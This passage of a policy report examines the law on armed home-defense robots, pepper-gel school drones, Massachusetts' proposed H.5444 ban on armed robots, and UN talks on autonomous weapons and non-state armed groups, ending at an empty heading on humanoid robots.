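Lawyers have already connected these cases with robots, as Meyerowitz (2019) did in *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots*. A modern robot could have much of the discretion that the California court found lacking in a pistol triggered by a wire. It could recognize family members, notice a firefighter's uniform, tell a crowbar from a gun, order a stranger to leave and wait for a reply. A robot with these abilities would probably not have shot the boy in *Ceballos*.

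For a home robot, recognizing someone is different from judging whether that person is a threat. An unfamiliar face at two in the morning could belong to a burglar, a drunken neighbor at the wrong door or a daughter's boyfriend. Self-defense also depends on what the defender believed about a particular attack, and an owner who is asleep or at work has no belief about an intruder they have never seen. A court could treat the robot's assessment as the owner's, but none seems to have done so, and the spring-gun cases suggest that courts would not.

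A robot also has less reason to shoot. A person facing a gunman may fire early because waiting could be fatal, but a robot that waits risks only property. It can block a hallway, sound an alarm or use pepper spray, and often needs deadly force only if someone is about to hurt a person in the house. An autonomous robot could then save a life when nobody is able to press a button. This is the strongest argument for allowing such robots, but allowing them would require a new law, at least in Iowa and probably in California.

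*AI and Autonomous Weapons Under the Second Amendment* notes that American military policy requires broad human involvement in decisions about using an autonomous weapon, but not manual control of it. That standard makes more sense for an army, whose commanders plan attacks and answer for them, than for a homeowner who switches on a robot before going to sleep.

### Who would be liable

If a robot fires on its own and hurts someone, the owner is the obvious person to sue or prosecute. The Brineys were liable even though they were away when their gun went off, because they had set it. An owner who says "the robot decided" is in much the same position. The robot's good record of recognizing people might persuade a jury that the owner wasn't reckless, but its judgment still wouldn't count as the owner's.

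The victim could also sue the manufacturer for a defective design or inadequate warnings. A 2005 federal law shields gun makers from many suits over crimes committed with their products but allows some claims about defects. It is unclear whether the law would cover a robot with a gun inside. A company that stayed involved after the sale would face further claims. The maker of the Gunba, for example, would store video, watch for tampering and be able to switch a robot off when police planned a raid. If an officer died because the company failed to switch off a robot, the officer's family would have a strong reason to sue.

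### From one owner to an armed group

The right in *Heller* belongs to individuals, and states have much more freedom to restrict armed groups. In 1879 Herman Presser led about 400 armed members of a German workers' society through Chicago on horseback. Illinois law required groups to get the state's permission before organizing as military companies or drilling or parading with arms, and a court fined Presser $10 for violating it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Presser v. Illinois* (1886).

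Part of the reasoning in *Presser* is out of date, because the Court held in 2010 that the Second Amendment binds the states as well as the federal government. But the majority in *Heller* read *Presser* as allowing states to ban private paramilitary organizations. More than half the states have bans like Illinois's, and about half make it a crime to train people to use weapons in a civil disorder. Prosecutors rarely bring charges under these laws, but cities can use them in civil court. After the violent 2017 rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, the city obtained court orders that barred several groups from returning as armed units.

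If the 50 men who patrol Guajes de Ayala lived in a state with such a ban, their organization would probably violate it even without armed drones, however real the threat. Adding armed drones would make their legal position worse.

These laws are harder to apply to one person with a dozen armed robots, because legislators wrote them for people who associate, drill and parade together. States could close this gap by limiting how many armed machines one person may operate, or by treating a coordinated fleet as a military unit.

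### Drones against school shooters

The closest thing to a defense robot in American buildings today is a remotely piloted drone. Campus Guardian Angel, a service from the Austin company Mithril Defense, stations drones in schools to confront an attacker before the police arrive. The company doesn't need a constitutional right to do this, because states and schools are inviting it.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026) counted nine schools in July, with three in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado. Blad's *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (2026) reports that the first was Deltona High School, near Orlando, which has about 1,700 students and planned to install 39 drones. DroneXL (2026) named Georgia's five schools in June, but the Inquirer reported in July that the state had not finalized its choice. The company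 has tested the system in one Texas district, which has not signed a contract.

A teacher raises the alarm with an app or a panic button. Pilots in Austin then release the drones from boxes in the school and fly them using on-board cameras and a detailed digital model of the building (DroneXL, *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways*, 2026). The company aims to reach an attacker within 15 seconds (Roebuck, *Could drones stop a school shooter?*, 2026). The pilots can use sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel, or ram the attacker with a drone at up to 60 miles per hour.

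Published prices vary. The Texas Tribune's *Texas company pitches drone response to school shootings* gives about $8 per student a month including installation, or about $163,000 a year at Deltona. Government Technology reported $4 per student a month plus $15,000 for each box of six drones. At those rates, Deltona's first year would cost about $187,000, close to the $186,000 average per school in Florida's $557,000 trial. Florida has since approved another $564,000. Georgia set aside about $550,000, and the Colorado school is paying for its own drones.

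The evidence that the system works comes from simulations, drills with police and about 25 demonstrations. No one has used it in a real shooting. Florida plans to count violent incidents, measure response times, and ask students, parents and staff whether they feel safer. It will learn little from this about whether drones stop shooters, because the chance of a shooting at any of the nine schools in a given year is well under 1 percent. Education Week had counted 13 school shootings with injuries or deaths in 2026 by late May, in a country with roughly 100,000 public schools. Surprise drills run by outsiders, with actors playing fleeing students and plainclothes officers, would be more informative.

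Curtis Lavarello, a school security consultant, fears a pilot could hit those people by mistake. Michael Dorn, another consultant, told Blad that attackers move quickly and that several teachers may press their buttons at once, which makes it hard to know where to send the drones. The drones can break some windows but can't get through a closed door unless someone opens it. The Washington Times (2025) reported concern that an attacker could barricade a room with children inside. Jaclyn Corin, who survived the 2018 shooting in Parkland, Florida, would rather schools spend their limited money and attention on prevention.

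Using pepper gel on someone who is shooting at students would easily meet the tests of necessity and proportionality. Ramming the wrong person with the drone would be a serious error. The drone weighs six pounds, according to Yona's *Spicy Solution or Recipe for Disaster?* At 60 miles per hour it carries roughly twice the energy of a 9mm bullet, though it spreads the blow over a much larger area. Yona thinks it is unsettled whether an injured student could win damages from the school or whether the school would be immune. She also asks whether someone shot at a school without drones could sue it for not having them.

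The company says the drones are for potentially lethal situations. They wouldn't break up a fist fight, but they could respond if a student pulled a knife. That distinction is sensible, but a pilot hundreds of miles away would have to make it in seconds from video of a crowded hallway.

In 2022, days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, Axon, which makes the Taser, proposed a similar system: drones that a person could use to stun school attackers from a distance. Its outside ethics board had already opposed even a small trial with police. Nine of the 12 members resigned, and Axon halted the project. The board worried about stunning innocent students and about hackers, and both worries apply to the pepper-gel drones. Mithril's founder also says Uvalde inspired him, but he took his proposal to state legislators, who agreed to pay for it. Yona writes that there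 was allegedly talk of also arming the school drones with Tasers and pellet guns, and that the school refused because the weapons might hit the wrong person.

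## Massachusetts' bill to ban armed robots

On May 20, 2026, the Massachusetts House voted 155 to 1 for H.5444, a bill that would make it a crime to own an armed robot, even one meant to protect a home. The bill went to a Senate committee the next day and missed a July 31 deadline, so it will probably die when the session ends in early January. North Carolina and several other states already ban armed drones, but no state seems to have a law that also covers armed ground robots. A ban on possession would mostly affect hobbyists, sellers and local militias, because anyone planning a bombing already risks a much longer sentence.

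### What counts as an armed robot

The Massachusetts Legislature's bill, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), defines a "robotic device" as one that can move, navigate or fly and that operates at a distance from its operator or supervisor. The device may act on commands, sensor data or both. This definition covers remotely piloted drones and autonomous armed robots, with the same penalties for both.

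The bill treats armed robots alike whether they fire by themselves or need a person's approval, which makes the ban easier to enforce. Prosecutors don't have to prove what the software could do on the day police found the robot, and owners can't avoid the ban by adding a button that a person must press to fire. But the owner of a robot like Szymanski's Gunba, which fires only when a person confirms each shot, would face the same sentence as the owner of one that shoots people by itself.

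The bill defines a "weapon" as anything designed to kill, injure or incapacitate someone, or to threaten to do so, including firearms, explosives and chemical irritants. Adults in Massachusetts can buy pepper spray without a license, but mounting it on a robot would become a crime. Pepper-gel drones like those in some Florida schools would also be illegal unless the attorney general allowed them.

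Defendants could dispute the word "designed" in court. The seller of the Thermonator, the robot dog with a flamethrower, says it is for largely peaceful tasks, and a defense lawyer could argue that a tool designed to burn brush isn't designed to hurt anyone. A drone that injures people by ramming them might also escape the ban, because nothing is mounted on it. It is also unclear whether a humanoid robot that picks up a gun is "equipped" with one.

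### Eighteen months in custody

The bill would ban knowingly making, modifying, selling, transferring, possessing or operating an armed robot. A first offense would carry either two and a half to five years in state prison or 18 months to two and a half years in a house of correction, a county jail for shorter sentences. Judges could not suspend the sentence, and nobody could get parole before serving 18 months. A fourth offense would carry 10 to 15 years.

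Massachusetts has the same 18-month minimum for carrying a gun without a license. But a gun owner can apply for a license, while the bill creates no license for armed robots and has no exception for self-defense. If Marion, the 76-year-old in Szymanski's example, lived in Massachusetts, the ordinary law of self-defense might excuse him for shooting the intruder. Under the bill, he could still go to jail for having bought the Gunba, unless a court held that the Second Amendment protected it.

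The bill also makes it a crime to threaten, criminally harass or physically restrain someone with a robot, armed or not. A first offense carries up to two and a half years in custody, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. Someone who terrorizes a neighbor with a camera drone might therefore only pay a fine, while someone who keeps a pepper-spray robot in a garage would have to serve 18 months, a difference that is hard to justify.

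People harmed by a violation could sue for damages or ask a court to stop it, and a defendant who lost would pay their legal fees. They could sue even if prosecutors didn't bring charges, so companies might worry more about these lawsuits than about the criminal penalties.

The ban would not apply to the US Department of Defense, the Massachusetts National Guard, or defense companies working under a Pentagon contract. The attorney general could grant waivers to defense companies for other work, to developers of technology that detects or prevents the unauthorized arming of robots, and for education or entertainment. An event like MSCHF's, in which internet users steered a Spot robot armed with a paintball gun, would probably need an entertainment waiver. The bill has no exemption or waiver for homeowners or private security companies.

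### The federal ban on armed drones

In almost every respect, H.5444 goes further than Section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, which already bans flying a drone equipped with a dangerous weapon without the Federal Aviation Administration's authorization.

| | H.5444 | Section 363 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Drones and ground robots | Drones only |
| Banned acts | Making, modifying, selling, transferring, possessing, operating | Operating |
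| Weapons | Anything designed to threaten, incapacitate or injure a person, including irritants | Anything used for, or readily capable of, causing death or serious injury |
| Penalty for a first violation | At least 18 months in custody | Civil fine of up to $25,000, before adjustment for inflation |

Section 363 does not apply to the Thermonator, because it walks rather than flies, or to an armed drone that is owned but not flown. Other federal laws restrict some weapons, such as bombs and machine guns, whatever they are attached to. Those laws leave a gap for an ordinary pistol or a can of pepper spray on a robot dog, which H.5444 would close in Massachusetts.

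### California's veto and New York's proposals

California came closer to a similar law. Both chambers of its legislature passed AB 2681 unanimously, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 22, 2024. He objected that it would limit useful police work with robots and restrict when police could use force through them, according to *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*, an analysis by the law firm Mintz. Since his objection was about police, he might not have vetoed a ban limited to civilians.

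New York legislators have proposed armed-robot bans for civilians and for police in separate bills. Senate bill S3133 would ban selling, transferring or modifying robots and drones with mounted weapons, whether remote-controlled or AI-powered (*New York law to ban civilians from weaponizing robots*). An earlier bill, S6418, would have barred police from using armed robots or using any robot for surveillance, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2022), which campaigns to limit federal power. Human Rights Watch (2021) urged other governments to copy a New York City proposal to stop the city's police from using armed robots. None of these proposals appears to have become law. A Montana proposal described in Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* would have covered everyone, including local police.

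### What police could still do

H.5444's exemption for police covers disposing of explosives, destroying property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and related testing and training. This is narrower than the Athol Daily News report that police could use armed robots for bomb disposal or imminent threats. Officers could use a robot to blow open a door and reach a hostage, but not to shoot the hostage-taker. The exemption would not cover what Dallas police did in 2016, when they used a robot carrying a bomb to kill a gunman who had murdered five officers.

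Civil-liberties groups mostly want stricter limits than these bills set. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argued in June 2026 that governments should not buy armed robots or drones for police, and should ban police from using any robot or drone to harm people, even with pepper spray or rubber bullets. It warned that whether American police arm their drones depends more on manufacturers' ethics than on law. The chief executive of Skydio, a major supplier of police drones, had just said the company was wrong to suggest that it would stop the military from arming Skydio drones.

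Guariglia (2026) writes in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that no laws protect Americans from armed police drones and robots. This is a slight exaggeration, because Maine and Virginia bar police from using armed drones, but it is close to true for ground robots. H.5444 would give EFF much of what it wants on the use of force, but police could still own armed robots, and the state's public safety secretary would write the detailed rules.

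The Policing Project describes a concern that officers may use force more readily against a figure on a screen than against a person in front of them. Police might reply that an officer who isn't in danger has less reason to shoot. Both effects are plausible, and American police have used armed robots against people too rarely to measure which is larger. The Policing Project also says that weapons can misfire and that hackers could take over a robot.

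H.5444 does much less about unarmed police robots than its supporters suggest. The original bill, which the ACLU of Massachusetts backed, required police to get a warrant before sending a robot onto private property, except in an emergency. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2025), the committee draft from October, applied its warrant rule to every police robot and required agencies to report each use. The version the House passed limits both requirements to robots with a weapon or a disrupter, a tool for disabling bombs.

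Michael Day, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, nevertheless told the House that police would need a warrant to send in a drone or robot wherever they would need one to enter in person, and his office said the same in Winchester News' *Rep. Michael S. Day helps pass civil rights and technology bill*. Their description matches the October draft. Under the bill that passed, camera drones, which police fly far more often than armed ones, would face only existing limits in constitutional and other law.

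### How the bill stalled in the Senate

The Senate sent H.5444 to its Ways and Means Committee on May 21, and LegiScan's bill-tracking record, *MA H5444* (2026), lists no later action. The bill was still in committee on September 2, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026). The same committee has had a Senate version, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (2025), since September 2025. No senator seems to have publicly opposed either bill.

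Massachusetts lawmakers used to finish nearly all major business by July 31 in election years. NEPM's *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (2026) explains that new rules allow formal votes after that date, but only on bills that both chambers had passed and begun to negotiate by then. The Senate had not voted on H.5444, and Progressive Mass' *What Happened on the Last Day of the Formal Legislative Session?* (2026) does not list it among ongoing negotiations.

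That leaves informal sessions, in which any one lawmaker can block a bill, according to Streetsblog Massachusetts (2024). The House would have to approve H.5444 again before it reached the governor, so John Gaskey, the Republican who cast the only vote against it, could stop it alone. Gaskey did not speak on the bill, and the reason for the vote is unknown. The same day, Gaskey was also the only member to oppose mandatory screening of newborns for a common virus, calling it a violation of parents' rights.

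Mintz suggested in June that lawmakers could add the robot ban to a large economic development bill, which was still being negotiated on July 31. There is no public sign that they did. Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27* (2026) reports that neither chamber held a recorded vote that week. Lawmakers have until January 5 to finish. If H.5444 dies, its supporters will have to file a new bill. Athol Daily News reports that lawmakers have filed similar legislation every session since 2017.

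### Whom a possession ban reaches

Day gave the House two examples of the danger. In November 2024 authorities arrested a Tennessee man who was preparing to attack an energy substation with a bomb on a drone. In May 2026 a court sentenced an Arizona teenager to prison for planning to detonate an explosive attached to a drone at a Phoenix Pride parade. Day's office said attacks with armed drones and robots were happening "with increasing regularity" across the country, but neither of these plots resulted in an attack.

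Both plans were already serious crimes. Federal prosecutors charged the Tennessee man with attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction, which can carry a life sentence, and someone who accepts that risk won't be deterred by another 18 months. A possession ban could still let police step in earlier, because prosecutors would have to prove only that the owner knowingly had an armed robot, not what the owner planned to do with it. But possession becomes a crime only once the weapon is on the robot, and an attacker may wait until minutes before launch to attach it.

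Hobbyists are much easier to deter. In 2015 a Connecticut teenager posted videos of home-built drones that fired a handgun and a flamethrower, and the local police said the law seemed not to have kept up with the technology. Someone who arms a drone for an online audience would probably reconsider if the video could help convict them of a crime with a mandatory jail sentence. An owner who keeps quiet is harder to catch, because police would usually find the robot only through a complaint or while searching for something else.

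Sellers are probably the easiest to stop, since they advertise and have addresses and bank accounts. A company in another state would risk prosecution if it shipped an armed robot to Massachusetts, and many would refuse such orders. The ban would not affect sales of unarmed robots, so a buyer could still order a Unitree Go2 and arm it at home.

A local militia that operates openly would also have good reason to comply. Under H.5444, a prosecutor could charge each owner separately, without having to prove that members organized or trained together, as laws against private armies require. A convicted member would normally also lose the right to own guns under federal law, which may frighten militia members more than 18 months in jail would.

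Groups already outside the law have much less to lose by violating a ban. Mexico's strict gun laws have not disarmed its cartels, and the self-defense group in Guajes de Ayala gets its rifles from the cartels. A possession ban in Guerrero would give police one more charge against cartel members they rarely arrest. If the villagers ever armed their drones, the ban would make them criminals too, and police could find them more easily than cartel members.

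In 1975, Massachusetts began requiring at least a year in jail for carrying a gun without a license. Glenn Pierce and William Bowers found that gun assaults in Boston then fell, but assaults with other weapons rose by more. Gun robberies and gun killings also fell, and the researchers credited the publicity more than the punishment. A robot ban might likewise discourage casual owners mainly through publicity, which wouldn't require an 18-month minimum sentence. Most people who gave up an armed robot could still get an ordinary gun, so the ban would mainly prevent attacks that need a robot, such as those made from a distance.

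## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons and the groups outside them

A ban like the one in Massachusetts would apply only within the state, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed creating one in Geneva since 2014. On November 21, 2026, they agreed to spend two more years working on an "instrument", but did not commit to making it binding. Their working draft mostly covers what states should do with their own weapons and would not require them to outlaw private possession. Armed groups fighting a civil war must already spare civilians, whatever weapon they use. Some groups have also kept written promises to give up landmines.

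### A convention that needs everyone to agree

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 framework to which states can add protocols on particular weapons. Its five protocols cover landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The most recent dates from 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Løvold writes for the newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

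The Convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Myanmar is not a party, and neither is Iran, which has probably done more than any other state to supply armed groups with drones.

In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, from the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands, calls this a carefully crafted formula. The wording let the experts draft the contents of a possible treaty before the parties had agreed to have one. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on September 4, 2026.

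### What the experts drafted

*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the expert group's December draft, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon can still qualify if a person has set the target's parameters, or if it only injures people or damages objects.

In September, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that a later version of the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. A weapon meets the definition if the people planning the attack give it a category of targets and it chooses among them, but not if they have picked the targets themselves, such as a particular formation.

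On that reading, a drone that uses terminal guidance to follow a truck its pilot has marked would not count. The Russian drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia probably would, because its software reportedly searched for propane tanks, although people had chosen the gas station. A farm drone would also count if someone had added a weapon and software that picks targets.

The December draft would forbid using such weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited". It also calls for states to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. States should also make sure that someone can switch the weapon off in time, or that it can disable itself.

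Several safeguards were cut on the last day of the September session. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats had pushed to delete a requirement for a person to review targets chosen by artificial intelligence before an attack. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, writes that provisions on ethics and on predictable, reliable operation were also cut, and that the two countries each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting. Tan works for Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency with an interest in embarrassing Washington, but Austria's delegate gave a similar account a week later, complaining that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

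### Who wants a treaty

Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to keep its weapons under human control, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States also argues that existing law is enough and prefers voluntary guidelines, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Turkey accepted the experts' report on the understanding that it created no new obligations.

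China supported developing rules within the Convention and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate, which left it free to side with either camp. Britain wanted to build on the report in the same forum but did not call for a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama called for a treaty and proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027.

On October 29, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for the Convention's members to move on to negotiations. Only Russia, the United States, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. That vote overstates support for a treaty, because the resolution called for "an instrument" without specifying that it should be binding. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count from the November conference, which is much lower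 but still a large majority of the Convention's parties if all 98 belong to it.

Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on November 16. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the treaty's supporters then gave up one term after another. A "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, Russia was still refusing the word "negotiate" and any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the supporters had dropped both, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028.

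The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement. It keeps every major military power in the talks. But the final mandate lets Russia and the United States refuse a binding text again in 2028, and nothing that happened in November suggests they will have changed their positions by then.

### Private owners and militias in the draft

The December draft includes non-state armed groups under the term "parties to armed conflict" but never names them. It affirms that parties and individuals remain responsible for what they do with autonomous weapons. Its basic prohibitions apply to anyone fighting in a war, but its practical measures, such as training operators and testing the weapon in realistic conditions, are addressed to states.

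The draft would not require governments to make private possession a crime. Under it, states "must take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations of international law" by people under their jurisdiction. Someone who keeps an armed robot in a garage in peacetime violates no international law, so this duty would not cover that person. By contrast, the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines requires its members to impose criminal penalties on people who do what it forbids states to do, which includes making and stockpiling mines.

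The draft's clause on transfers has a similar weakness. States would have to refrain from transferring autonomous weapons "that cannot be used in compliance with IHL" (international humanitarian law, or the laws of war). This test depends only on the weapon, regardless of who receives it. An army could lawfully use a tank-hunting drone in an empty desert, so the clause would let a state give the same drone to a militia fighting in a town, though other agreements might forbid the transfer.

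Negotiators could borrow better wording from two existing texts. The Convention's landmine protocol, as amended in 1996, bans transferring mines to anyone except a state or an authorized state agency. Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state to outlaw the possession of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors. Applying the resolution's model to drones would be harder, because a camera drone, a small computer and a downloaded program are all legal until somebody combines them with a weapon.

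The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and helps victims of war, warned in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons made to attack people, and that criminals or terrorists may use them. The ICRC proposed banning any autonomous weapon that a person's presence can trigger, and limiting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The July draft of the experts' report contained neither rule.

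A ban on machines that target people would be the most useful new rule for the groups in this report. A village commander could understand it, and police could apply it without studying how a battle was planned. It would also cover the machines that cartels and gangs are most tempted to use, since their enemies are rarely in tanks. The main argument against the ban is that software might one day distinguish fighters from civilians better than a frightened 19-year-old can. That may prove true of a well-funded army's software, but it is a poor reason to let militias experiment with these weapons.

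### The law that already binds armed groups

Every state has joined the Geneva Conventions. Armed groups can't sign them, but Article 3, which is common to all four conventions, applies to civil wars and binds "each Party to the conflict", including the rebels. It protects people who are taking no active part in the fighting, including soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. It bans murder, torture and hostage-taking.

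Customary law consists of rules that are binding because states consistently follow them and regard them as law. It requires both armies and armed groups to distinguish military targets from civilians, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain, and take feasible precautions.

Suppose a resistance unit in Myanmar sends a drone to patrol ten kilometres of road for two hours and attack any army truck it finds. The commander can check the first rule only for army trucks as a category, not for each truck the drone attacks. If traders on that road drive the same model of truck as the army, the drone can't tell them apart, and launching it would be an indiscriminate attack. Choosing a road that the army has closed to civilians would greatly reduce the risk of hitting them.

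The commander also has to weigh the civilian harm in advance for every place along the road where the drone might find a truck. A truck parked in a market at noon could be a lawful target, but attacking it there with a large bomb could still be unlawful. A pilot could see the market and wait, but a unit with no link to its drone would have to leave the market out of the search area or launch at night.

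Which precautions are feasible depends partly on a group's resources. A unit with no test range can't run the trials that a rich army can. But if its members have no idea how often the software mistakes a bus for a truck, they can't anticipate what the drone will attack, and they should not release it near civilians. Existing law is therefore already strict for poorly equipped groups, and the draft's rule on effects that nobody can anticipate would mainly make this explicit.

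A drone that searched for human targets would be even harder to use lawfully, because it would have to detect that a soldier had dropped his rifle or was bleeding on the ground. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people would not create a significant risk of violations.

If the drone kills traders, the people who released it and their commanders can be held legally responsible. The International Criminal Court can try members of armed groups for deliberately attacking civilians in a civil war, but its statute lists excessive accidental harm as a crime only in wars between states. A commander in a civil war who recklessly used bad software might therefore escape conviction there, though a national court could still convict him.

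A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it. Armed groups may not use inherently indiscriminate weapons, but neither they nor anyone else has to review whether a weapon is lawful before they use it.

### Violence that is not a war

These rules apply only if the violence amounts to an armed conflict. International courts treat fighting within a country as an armed conflict if it is intense enough and the groups are organized enough. Myanmar clearly qualifies, but Mexico is harder to classify. Researchers at the Geneva Academy, a Swiss law institute, have treated the fighting between the army and CJNG as an armed conflict, while Mexico's government deals with the cartels as criminals. The clashes around Guajes de Ayala involve organized men with rifles and bombs, but a court might find them too sporadic.

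If there is no armed conflict, the laws of war do not apply, and a cartel member who uses a drone to kill villagers is a murderer under Mexican law. The victims lose little legal protection, because murder is a crime in every country and criminal law has no concept of acceptable civilian losses. The difference is greater for fighters, because outside a war nobody may kill a gunman just for belonging to the other side.

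The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons extended it to civil wars in 2001 but left out riots and isolated acts of violence. A new protocol with the same scope would not cover an armed robot owned by a gang in a peaceful city or by a homeowner in Ohio. The ICRC notes that police who used autonomous weapons against people would probably violate human rights law, which allows force only as a last resort. But human rights law mainly restrains governments, so private owners are subject to their own country's criminal law.

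### Keeping drones from terrorists

The Security Council has gone further than the Geneva talks in addressing the supply of weapons. In August 2017 it unanimously adopted Resolution 2370, which recalls the duty of all states to stop the supply of weapons to terrorists and specifically mentions drones and their components. That duty has been binding since 2001.

But the Council has never agreed on a general definition of a terrorist. Its sanctions list includes JNIM and Islamic State's West African branch, so any state that let a dealer supply them would be breaking a clear rule. Each government decides for itself whether most other groups are terrorists. In February 2025 the United States designated CJNG, La Nueva Familia Michoacana and Cárteles Unidos as terrorist organizations, and Cárteles Unidos includes former self-defense groups. Myanmar's military calls the National Unity Government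 and the People's Defense Forces terrorists, so a rule that depends on the label can help a junta cut off supplies to its opponents as well as support an embargo on al-Qaeda's allies.

The Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee followed in December 2023 with the Abu Dhabi guiding principles on terrorists' use of drones. These non-binding principles encourage governments to assess the threat, regulate drones and work with manufacturers. They are mostly useful as a checklist for countries that have no drone rules. Neither document was written with autonomous targeting in mind, but a ban on supplying drones and parts also covers machines that choose their own targets.

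### What happened when groups promised to give up landmines

Geneva Call, a Swiss organization founded in 2000, asks armed groups to accept humanitarian rules in their own name. A group does so by signing a "Deed of Commitment", which the canton of Geneva keeps. The first deed bans antipersonnel mines and requires the group to report on its progress and admit monitors. More than 50 groups have signed it.

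Some groups kept their word in ways outsiders could see. The Polisario Front, which wants independence for Western Sahara, signed in 2005 and had destroyed about 20,000 stored mines by 2019. It gave up these weapons while facing a much stronger army, so its promise is hard to dismiss as public relations.

Other cases are less clear. The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) signed in 2006, but Turkey continued to accuse it of laying mines. In May 2009 a mine killed seven Turkish soldiers near Çukurca, and officials blamed the PKK. Evidence later emerged that Turkish troops had laid the mine on a commander's orders. Monitors need access to the site to check such claims, but governments often refuse to let them visit rebels.

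The record probably makes the deed look more effective than it is, because groups choose whether to sign, and those that depend heavily on mines have the most reason not to. In *Compliant Rebels* (2015), the political scientist Hyeran Jo found that groups seeking legitimacy at home or abroad are more likely to follow humanitarian rules. Myanmar's National Unity Government, which wants foreign recognition, fits that description, but La Nueva Familia Michoacana does not.

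Geneva Call does not appear to have a deed on autonomous weapons. Such a deed would be harder to monitor than the mine pledge. Inspectors can count mines and watch them explode, but a group can delete a targeting program in front of a visitor and keep a copy on a phone. A promise never to launch a drone without a pilot watching until impact might work better, because investigators could look for the radio or cable in the wreckage.

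### Would a treaty make any difference?

The case against a treaty is that armed groups would ignore it. A cartel that bombs villages already breaks laws that carry much longer sentences than any treaty would bring. The governments with the most advanced weapons may also refuse to join. Five European countries, including Poland and Finland, have recently left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia, and if democracies abandon a treaty under pressure, insurgents are unlikely to obey one.

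Supporters of a treaty can reply that armed groups get many of their weapons from states, through gifts, theft, capture or corrupt sales. The landmine treaty greatly reduced that supply. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stored antipersonnel mines, the number of countries that make them has fallen from over 50 to about a dozen, and legal trade in them has nearly stopped. The treaty also gave Geneva Call a basis for asking armed groups to renounce mines, which they would have had little reason to do while every army still used them.

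Armed groups responded to the shortage by making their own mines. By the late 2010s, improvised mines were causing more recorded casualties than factory-made ones. This suggests that a treaty works best against weapons that are hard to build at home. It doesn't prove that the treaty failed, because the groups might have laid both kinds if they could have obtained factory-made ones.

Autonomous drones fall somewhere in between, because the parts are easy to get but reliable software that finds a military truck in bad light, among civilian traffic, is much harder to produce. Armies are now paying companies to develop it. A treaty that kept finished targeting systems out of export catalogues and away from proxies would leave most groups with cruder ones. Some groups would use them anyway, and more civilians might die from each launch, but there would probably be far fewer launches.

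That benefit depends on who joins. Iran could keep supplying the Houthis from outside the Convention, and a protocol without Russia, the United States or China would leave out the states whose software is most worth stealing. Still, the landmine treaty offers a precedent. A group of willing states completed it outside the Convention in 1997, a year after the Convention's members failed to agree on a ban, and Russia, the United States and China have never joined it. Løvold expects supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty to look outside the Convention now. If they do, they will no longer need Russia's consent to add a ban on transfers to armed groups or a duty to punish private makers.

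## Humanoids on sale before the rules are written

While governments negotiate over autonomous weapons, anyone with $4,900 can order a humanoid, a general-purpose robot that has arms and either legs or wheels and is built to work in places made for people. The cheapest models have no fingers, and better ones often still need a person to steer them. Armed groups have good reasons to keep choosing drones for now. But most proposed rules are about weapons attached to a robot, and a robot with working hands could pick up a gun.

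### What a private buyer gets

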